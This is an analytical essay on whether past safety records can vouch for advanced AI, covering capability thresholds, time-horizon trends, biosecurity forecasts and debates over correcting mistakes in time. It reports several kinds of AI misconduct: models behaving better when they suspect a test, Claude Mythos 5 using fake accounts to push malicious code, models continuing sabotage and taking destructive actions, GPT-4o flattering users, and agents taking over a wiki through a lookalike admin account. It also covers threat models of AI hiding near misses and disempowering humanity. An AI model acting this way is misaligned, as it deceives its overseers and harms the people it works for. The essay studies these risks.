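A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system can cause a kind of harm it could not cause before. The leading developers list such thresholds in their safety frameworks and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Below a threshold, a developer can argue that the model isn't able to cause the harm. If it can't help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, it doesn't matter much who uses it or how it tends to behave. This argument is strong as long as the model lacks the ability, and until 2025 developers relied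 on it for their most serious risks.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards to keep it from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for these safeguards, though it had not established that it had. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological and chemical risks with ChatGPT agent, without definite evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high capability in cybersecurity.

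The argument that AI systems weren't capable enough to cause harm held up longer for a different danger, that they might take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. By early 2026 it was weakening there too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer show what the model couldn't do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to support its claim that the model could not easily replace its entry-level researchers.

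Anthropic later defined this threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

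Once a model can do the harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it, which adds a third factor to the product. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed without safeguards, and safeguards block 99 percent of those. Then 0.5 percent of all attempts still succeed, five times the rate when the model was weak and had no safeguards. To get back to 0.1 percent, the safeguards would have to block 99.8 percent.

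Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of one chemical and biological risk after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. A year without a disaster would not have revealed the gap.

Anthropic has promised to write an "affirmative case" for models that pass certain thresholds, setting out the main risks from misaligned goals and how it has reduced them. It called such cases "uncharted territory" and knew of no complete example from any developer. Its current reasoning relies partly on track record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in newer ones, but lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly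 with scale".

### How quickly a record goes out of date

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a smooth trend in the original data, with the best model's horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

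The earlier example shows what this could do to a record. Assume that the odds of success on a long, harmful task rise in proportion to the time horizon, that the agent makes an attempt in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and that people give it a million tasks a year:

| Year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Harmful events expected | Chance of a year without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |
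| 2 | 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 9% | 9 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 4 | 50% | 50 | Almost zero |

The 500-fold rise takes three years. After the first year, the company would probably have a clean record, with no sign of what would happen in the fourth. If the horizon doubled only every seven months, the same rise would take almost six years, leaving more time to notice that harm was becoming common.

We could instead count only experience with models whose horizon was at least half as long as that of today's best model. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, only the last 3.6 months count. If total use to date doubles every year, only 19 percent of all use falls in that period, even if everyone always switches to the newest model at once. By the rule of three, a clean record about a fifth as long is consistent with a harm rate about five times as high.

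This reasoning applies only to harms that take a long series of steps. A chatbot can give a suicidal person terrible advice in one message, and models could do that years ago. The fact that newer models can complete longer tasks is therefore no reason to discard the record of such harms.

The measurements are also less exact than the trend line suggests. In early 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time, which matters more for judging how outdated a record is, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

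It matters much more whether the trend holds outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, but these focused on those two fields, where models are easier to train because computers can check answers automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year.

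Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. The estimated horizon, meaning the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious objection to reading the chart as a description of ordinary jobs, but a weaker reason to keep relying on an old record of harms. If the horizon on real work were a thirty-third of the estimate and grew at the same rate, it would reach today's estimate after five doublings, or about 18 months. Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real work has been growing more slowly than the extrapolations predict, which would make the delay longer.

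### Forecasts of outbreaks

For the worst harms, nobody can wait for a rate to show up in the record, so researchers have asked people to forecast it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how it would change if AI reached certain abilities. These were the median answers from the experts:

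| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards included protection against "jailbreaks", which trick a model into answering forbidden requests, and laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The superforecasters gave similar estimates of the effect of AI's abilities. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

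Years without the harm could hardly confirm or refute these numbers, because by the rule of three it would take 200 such years to rule out even a yearly risk of 1.5 percent.

The true risk may not have risen to 1.5 percent when o3 passed the test. The forecasters had to guess how much success on a written test would help someone in a laboratory, and they may have guessed too high. To test this directly, a nonprofit, Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the Internet alone or the Internet and the AI models of mid-2025, and had some of the models' biological safeguards removed.

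Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome:

| Group | Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. A trial with so few successes could easily have missed a small benefit from AI, but it is strong evidence against the large benefit the forecasters expected. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, and the superforecasters' were the closest. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

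The people who worried that AI had already made novices dangerous were probably wrong about 2025. But the trial showed what novices couldn't do with the models of the time, and that kind of evidence goes out of date as models improve. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and 5 percent of the others. The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7 percent. They didn't expect such a result soon, predicting that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. We would learn much more about current models from repeating the trial than from another year without an outbreak.

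### When a model suspects a test

Once developers can't argue that a model is unable to do harm, they need to know what it is inclined to do, which they learn mostly by testing. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The tests had measured emissions accurately, but only under conditions that the cars' software could detect.

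An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI. It may identify a scenario with an invented company and an unlocked safe as a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

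Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1 of 10,000 real tasks, but only a hundredth as often when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in 96 percent of tests, testers will see about one attempt in 200,000 and underestimate the real rate twentyfold. More tests of the same kind would measure the lower rate more precisely but wouldn't correct the underestimate.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives evidence that at least some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. When researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, it did more covert harm, and when they added awareness, it did less. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026),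 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outsiders would need that estimate to correct the test results.

The same uncertainty affects the evidence that newer models are safer. During one of the UK institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but may not if it came from awareness of the test.

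### Better behaved and more dangerous

Total risk can rise even if the improvement in behaviour is real. Anthropic made this claim about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company's description of the model as its "best-aligned" so far and its statement that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, compares it to a mountain guide. Climbers hire the most skilled guides for the most dangerous climbs, so a careful expert may lead people into more danger than a careless beginner would.

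*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card, gives three reasons. A more capable model does more damage when it misbehaves. It also tends to choose more complicated methods that are harder to check at a glance. And people have a natural incentive to supervise a capable model less. The third reason resembles what happened in finance, where a good record led people to relax the checks that had helped produce it.

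*Overview*, another summary of the card, reports that the model took destructive actions in 0.8 percent of cases in the relevant tests, compared with 25 percent for a model two generations earlier, a 31-fold fall. But if people gave the new model ten times as many tasks, and its average mistake did five times as much damage, total harm would still rise by about 60 percent. The harm-benefit ratio could improve at the same time, since the extra tasks should also bring much more benefit. That would be a good result for an ordinary product, but it is less reassuring if the extra damage includes something irreversible.

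Behaviour hasn't improved steadily either. Anthropic found Mythos 5, a later model, slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. UK AISI researchers tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage that the researchers had started. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the older Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. The researchers found no unprompted sabotage by any of these models, but warned that the models' awareness of being tested might affect the results. The trend over several generations is encouraging, but a buyer of the next model can't assume that it will behave at least as well as the last.

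### Can people see new abilities coming?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, challenged a remaining defense of the record, that AI's abilities grow smoothly, so people will see a dangerous one coming and prepare. They described "emergent" abilities, such as adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, that small language models lacked and larger ones had. Performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, and nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the small models' results.

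In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests appeared under one of two scoring rules that gave no credit for a partly right answer. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit, the jumps they examined mostly became gradual improvements.

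A task with ten steps shows how both sides can be right. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes all ten 0.1 percent of the time. At 70 percent a step, it completes the task 3 percent of the time, and at 93 percent, about half the time. The reliability of each step less than doubles, but the rate of complete success rises about 500-fold.

Measuring the individual steps would have given plenty of warning that a count of completed tasks would have mostly missed until late in the process. A record of harm usually counts completed tasks, because a break-in that fails at the ninth step does no damage and may never be noticed. The Stanford result is therefore encouraging for people who test models in detail, but it offers little reassurance to people who rely on the absence of disasters.

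Forecasts based on trends have done fairly well, though forecasters have not always trusted them. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after one new model had reached roughly 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although the change to harder tasks makes the comparison loose. Such a forecast is accurate enough for a company to know that it should prepare for much stronger models within the year, but not to know in which month it will need a particular safeguard.

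### Five tests for a regime change

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests of whether AI is still developing in the way earlier technologies did:

| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of a regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple trends keep predicting performance | They fail abruptly in many areas |
| Self-improvement | AI does not improve itself without human oversight | AI materially improves its own training without oversight |
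| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data limit progress | These limits disappear |
| Absorption | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

At the end of 2026, trends still predict performance, but the doubling time has roughly halved, which extending the old trend line would not have shown. Developers still compete for chips and electricity. It is too early to judge how well schools and labour markets are adapting.

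The evidence on self-improvement has shifted furthest towards change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on research probably explained most of the acceleration. People still supervise that work, so it doesn't strictly meet Makrehchi's condition. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

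Governance is harder to score because it depends on whether people can still notice and correct failures. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This is a reason to worry about oversight, but it doesn't show that harm is already growing faster.

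Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to remain governable but thinks its extreme risks might not be. That is plausible, and it exposes a limitation of the tests, most of which concern AI as a whole. A perfectly predictable trend would pass the forecastability test even if it raised the success rate for one kind of harm from 0.1 to 50 percent. Someone who wants to rely on a clean record therefore has to consider each serious harm separately.

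## Whether mistakes with advanced AI can be corrected in time

A new AI model could cause harm that people couldn't predict from earlier records. The harm could still be tolerable if people noticed it, found the cause and fixed it before the harm grew too large. Aviation became safe this way. Whether people can do the same with AI matters most for harms whose likelihood they can't estimate from the past.

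### The case that correction will keep working

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case that mistakes with advanced AI can be corrected in time. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the Internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use that product. A new model may be available to everyone the day it comes out, but a hospital still has to test it, train staff to use it and decide who is liable for the model's mistakes.

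Slow adoption gives people time to correct errors. Suppose an AI system for hospitals has a dangerous flaw that takes a year to discover. The flaw can hurt far fewer patients if 2 percent of hospitals adopt the system in that year than if every hospital adopts it at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from damage. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands depends on a single chokepoint. AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would have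 to get steadily harsher to keep working. They point out that automated programs have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these programs, and defenders made them a core part of their work.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) revises some of the views in the first essay. It acknowledges that it was wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as just a cognitive bias. Companies now offer new abilities to hundreds of millions of people at once, so users no longer have years to get used to them. But the guide still argues that actual use lags far behind. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. A footnote concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems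 build better AI systems without human help.

More importantly, the later essay concedes that while slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs, an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. It therefore relies on defenders keeping up with attackers to limit misuse. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and planned to measure its progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still thought that people and organisations would set the pace of change. In their first tests, AI agents could not do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

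Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves, which is a problem for this position. If criminals can use a new hacking tool within a month and a hospital needs two years to replace its old software, the hospital is exposed for at least 23 months. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's efforts at resilience underwhelming so far, and blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. Their advice is good, but a forecast that harm will stay tolerable shouldn't be based on defences that haven't been built.

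*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, rejects the claims that AI will be adopted slowly and that people can control it without giving it the right goals. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, in one ending, exterminates humanity in 2030. Another critique, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that this isn't the main question, and it treats biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that someone can accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument.

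### Learning by releasing

OpenAI makes a developer's version of this case for iterative deployment, its term for releasing a series of gradually stronger systems. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that this approach gives society time to adapt and lets the company learn from real use, which it can't fully predict in a laboratory. In 2025 it explained that it had held back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, in 2019 because it then imagined that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive in a single moment. It now expected a continuous series of systems and expected to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

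Frequent releases of AI models make each surprise smaller and learning easier, but they don't give people any more time to respond. If ability grows tenfold a year and a company releases a model every two months, each model is about 1.5 times as capable as the last. A harm that takes six months to appear will still become visible only after three more releases, when the newest model is more than three times as capable as the one that caused it.

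OpenAI earns money from releases, so its preference for them isn't independent evidence that they are safe. It said in 2023 that the balance of benefits and dangers might shift, and that it would then change its plans significantly, but it didn't specify what would count as such a shift.

### Hidden problems and unasked questions

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that catastrophe is most likely where trial and error fails. People are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. If that works for AI, humanity probably survives. He concluded that people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't work.

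A mistake may go uncorrected because it is hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their code from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as many problems as before. He thinks developers do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This fixes some faults but also favours faults that raters overlook. He considers the objection that large organisations hide problems all the time without destroying the world, and replies that people in the twentieth century had no easy way to destroy it.

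People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds one, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing it as a generator wouldn't reveal that. An AI adviser might not help either, because people might not be able to judge its advice. If one adviser told a medieval lord that a strange powder would explode and another said it gave visions, a lord who had never seen gunpowder couldn't easily tell who was right.

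Officials had a chemist's warning about leaded petrol before it went on sale and didn't act on it, so better detection alone would not have been enough. Wentworth, who uses leaded petrol as his historical example, is only half right to describe its harms as hard to see and slow to appear.

His argument also starts from catastrophe and reasons backwards. If AI kills everyone, trial and error must have failed somewhere, but that doesn't make failure likely. A common reply is that he offers a false dichotomy between worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it doesn't. Suppose an advanced AI system has 20 serious flaws, and people have a 95 percent chance of catching each one in time. They have about a 36 percent chance of catching all 20. If they improve their chance of catching each flaw to 99 percent, their chance of catching all 20 rises to about 82 percent. Trial and error can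 work to different degrees, and improving it could be one of the best ways to prevent a catastrophe.

People can also practise finding hidden problems. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, and the one that didn't was the only team without access to the model's internal workings and training data. The experiment was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers knew what they had hidden and could confirm when a team had found it, whereas nobody can confirm that an audit of an ordinary model has found everything.

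### Does one attempt have to succeed?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must get an AI's goals right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to kill everyone. He thought the problem was solvable in principle, but scientists usually solve hard problems by failing many times, and they could not survive a failure on that try.

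People can learn from weaker systems, but Yudkowsky expects those lessons to fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people tested a system and those in which they use it. A system that can't seize power may behave well for that reason, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about a system that can. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, adds that there may be little time to learn. In the board game Go, AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within about a year.

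AI has not advanced through other kinds of work as fast as it did through Go. Its time horizon on METR's software tasks has been growing for years, and outside researchers tested many models during that time. That is more time to correct mistakes than there was with Go, though not much compared with the history of aviation.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that many harmless actions are critical tries in a trivial sense. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if it contains deadly poison, but poison is so unlikely that this doesn't matter. Having one try is therefore worrying only when failure is also reasonably likely. People sometimes succeed at something complicated the first time, as NASA did with the moon landing after rehearsing it with Apollo 10, which flew its lander to within about 15 kilometres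 of the surface. It is unclear whether AI developers can find rehearsals that are as close to the real thing.

Carlsmith ties the critical try to the point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. There are several ways to reach that point:

| What would be enough to disempower humanity | Can people avoid ever reaching this point? |
|---|---|
| One AI system acts alone | Perhaps, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single system |
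| Several systems work together | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to guard against others |
| Many systems seek power within a short time, without working together | Harder still, because cutting their communications would not be enough |
| Many systems seek power over a long time, without working together | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to notice and respond |

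The first row describes the version most people have in mind, which Carlsmith thinks is avoidable and worth avoiding. He is less hopeful about the next two. If superintelligent systems run cybersecurity and armies and supervise other systems, humans may depend on those systems not all turning against them within the same period.

Carlsmith also distinguishes having "one critical try" from having "no chance to learn". Developers might catch a system trying and failing to seize power, and they would learn a lot from that. They can learn from near misses, as NASA could have learned from the eroded O-rings, as long as the systems aren't good at hiding them. Carlsmith thinks much depends on whether systems can hide near misses, but he doesn't try to settle that question in his essay.

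A failed critical try would not necessarily mean extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates four steps: the first failure, its spread, people's failure to stop it, and their failure to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. It is easier to show that an AI could cause an enormous disaster than to show that nobody could recover from it.

### How the loop has worked for AI so far

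The first step in correcting a mistake is noticing it. In September 2026 it became public that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some of their edits came from an account whose name matched an administrator's except for one Cyrillic letter. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months earlier. If so, almost everyone else who might have learned from the incident was unaware of it during those months. United's warning before the 1974 TWA crash also stayed inside one company.

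Finding the cause of a fault can be slow even when the developer is trying hard. After users complained in August 2025 that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers, the company eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run the model. The first began on 5 August, and engineers did not finish fixing it everywhere until 18 September. The bugs were hard to diagnose because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines, the company's usual tests missed them, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

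Those were ordinary faults on computers that the company controlled. It is much harder to know whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, because the person may have had many other troubles. Doll could compare asbestos workers with the rest of the population, but when more than a billion people use AI, researchers may struggle to find similar people who don't.

Developers can respond quickly once they accept that something is wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. It blamed several changes that had been harmless separately, including new training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in trials with users, which supports Wentworth's worry about human ratings, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that the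 model was slightly off. But millions of users made the problem obvious within days, which counts against him.

Developers sometimes cannot reverse a release. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator with open weights, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a dataset used to train it contained images of child sexual abuse, and they recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where possible. In August 2024, the company Runway removed its copy from the main site for sharing models, but other copies stayed online, including on the same site.

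A developer can't repair a model's weights after releasing them openly. It can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone switch, and people who want the harmful behaviour have a reason to keep the old one. OpenAI acknowledged this when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Because it could not revoke access later, it first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. The test is sensible for an irreversible step, but it can't cover training methods that people invent later.

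Open weights help safety by letting outside researchers study the models closely, and they let hospitals run the models without sending patients' records to another company. What a model can do also limits the harm from releasing it. But if open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model delays some dangers by only those few months.

Even a closed model can be hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI had complete technical control over the model, but users had grown attached to it, as Collingridge would have expected.

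### Are the responses fast enough?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about one every two months. Development may get faster still. An OpenAI employee said the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with people still directing the experiments (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

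The last column of this table gives the growth in AI's time horizon over each period if it doubles every 3.6 months, METR's recent estimate:

| Response | Time taken | Growth in time horizon over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o | 3 days | 2% |
| Anthropic finds and fixes the bugs affecting Claude | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Regulators ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash | 4.5 months | 2.4 times |
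| The American law against intimate deepfakes goes from bill to full effect | 23 months | 84 times |
| The EU's AI Act goes from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | Nearly 2,000 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last for three years, so the bottom rows are illustrations rather than forecasts. A model's danger also doesn't grow in proportion to its time horizon. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that if safeguards started with a large margin, they may still be adequate after the gap between what AI can do and what people can control has widened.

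A law written in response to one model will probably take effect when people are using very different ones. OpenAI launched ChatGPT while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely addressed.

Regulators act much faster when they already have the power to do so. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from freeways within a week of the November incidents because its existing rules allowed it to suspend permits. The important question for AI is therefore whether an official can use an existing power before the next model is released. Passing a law to grant that power takes years, so legislators have to do it before they know exactly which harm they will face.

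Regulators can make mistakes too, and people disagree about whether those are easier to reverse. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that stopping AI for too long is a minor danger compared with stopping too late, because if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget to start again. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would keep extraordinary powers over research. In the history they cite, American officials eventually lifted most restrictions on encryption, but the surveillance powers that followed terrorist attacks with dynamite kept growing. A pause can also do irreversible harm, for example by delaying a medicine. Grace is right that a pause leaves more options open than extinction does, but that settles the matter only for people who think the risk of extinction is considerable.

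### What Pinker and Alexander disagreed about

In the autumn of 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, publicly debated how far the past is a guide to AI. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker had described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. His argument relies on the track record of this correction loop. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous.

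*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) answers that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would improve much, and each time they did. The 2022 post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* describes Pinker as more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander as more impressed by its abilities. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good reason for it to stop just before AI reaches human ability.

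Pinker then turns to Alexander's own forecasts. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November 2026, points out that 2027 was only about six weeks away and that *AI 2027*, when published, had called it the most likely year. Pinker acknowledges that the median estimates were later. The scenario also places the extermination in 2030, so a quiet 2027 would not refute it.

Alexander is more convincing about AI's abilities, since a method that has repeatedly underestimated AI deserves less trust the next time. But those underestimates were about what AI can do, while Pinker's evidence is about how engineers respond when something goes wrong. AI could keep improving as Alexander expects while engineers keep correcting it as Pinker expects. To extrapolate safely from earlier technologies, Pinker needs evidence that the people correcting AI can work as fast as the people improving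 it. Alexander needs evidence that they can't, because rising test scores don't show this.

### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong. An early sign of it would be AI agents writing open-ended research papers that expert reviewers accept. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have refuted some of their predictions in these areas or soon will. If so, they have underestimated AI's abilities, but their argument that mistakes can be corrected in time could still hold. Stronger evidence against that argument would be a serious attack that kept spreading for months because defenders could not repair systems fast enough, or AI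 systems that repeatedly got past developers' best controls.

Wentworth should become more hopeful if independent auditors keep finding flaws that others have hidden, including unexpected kinds, and developers then remove the causes, not just the symptoms. Carlsmith would worry less about a single system if the rest of the world's defences stayed well ahead of the strongest AI.

Yudkowsky is harder to persuade by observation, because he expects weak systems to seem safe until the critical try. Another year of good behaviour would fit his view as well as Pinker's. A better test would be whether researchers can predict, from weaker models, how a much stronger one will fail. If they kept getting this right across several large jumps in ability, that would be good evidence that lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. If each new model failed in ways nobody had predicted, people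 who trust that mistakes can be corrected in time should worry, even if every failure so far had been small.

Members of both camps have agreed on some measures that would produce this evidence. Their joint statement from November 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, supports independent audits, more openness from developers and stronger government capacity to track what AI can do. It also opposes letting AI control critical systems by itself or improve itself without anyone watching. The public learned about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki ten months after the statement.
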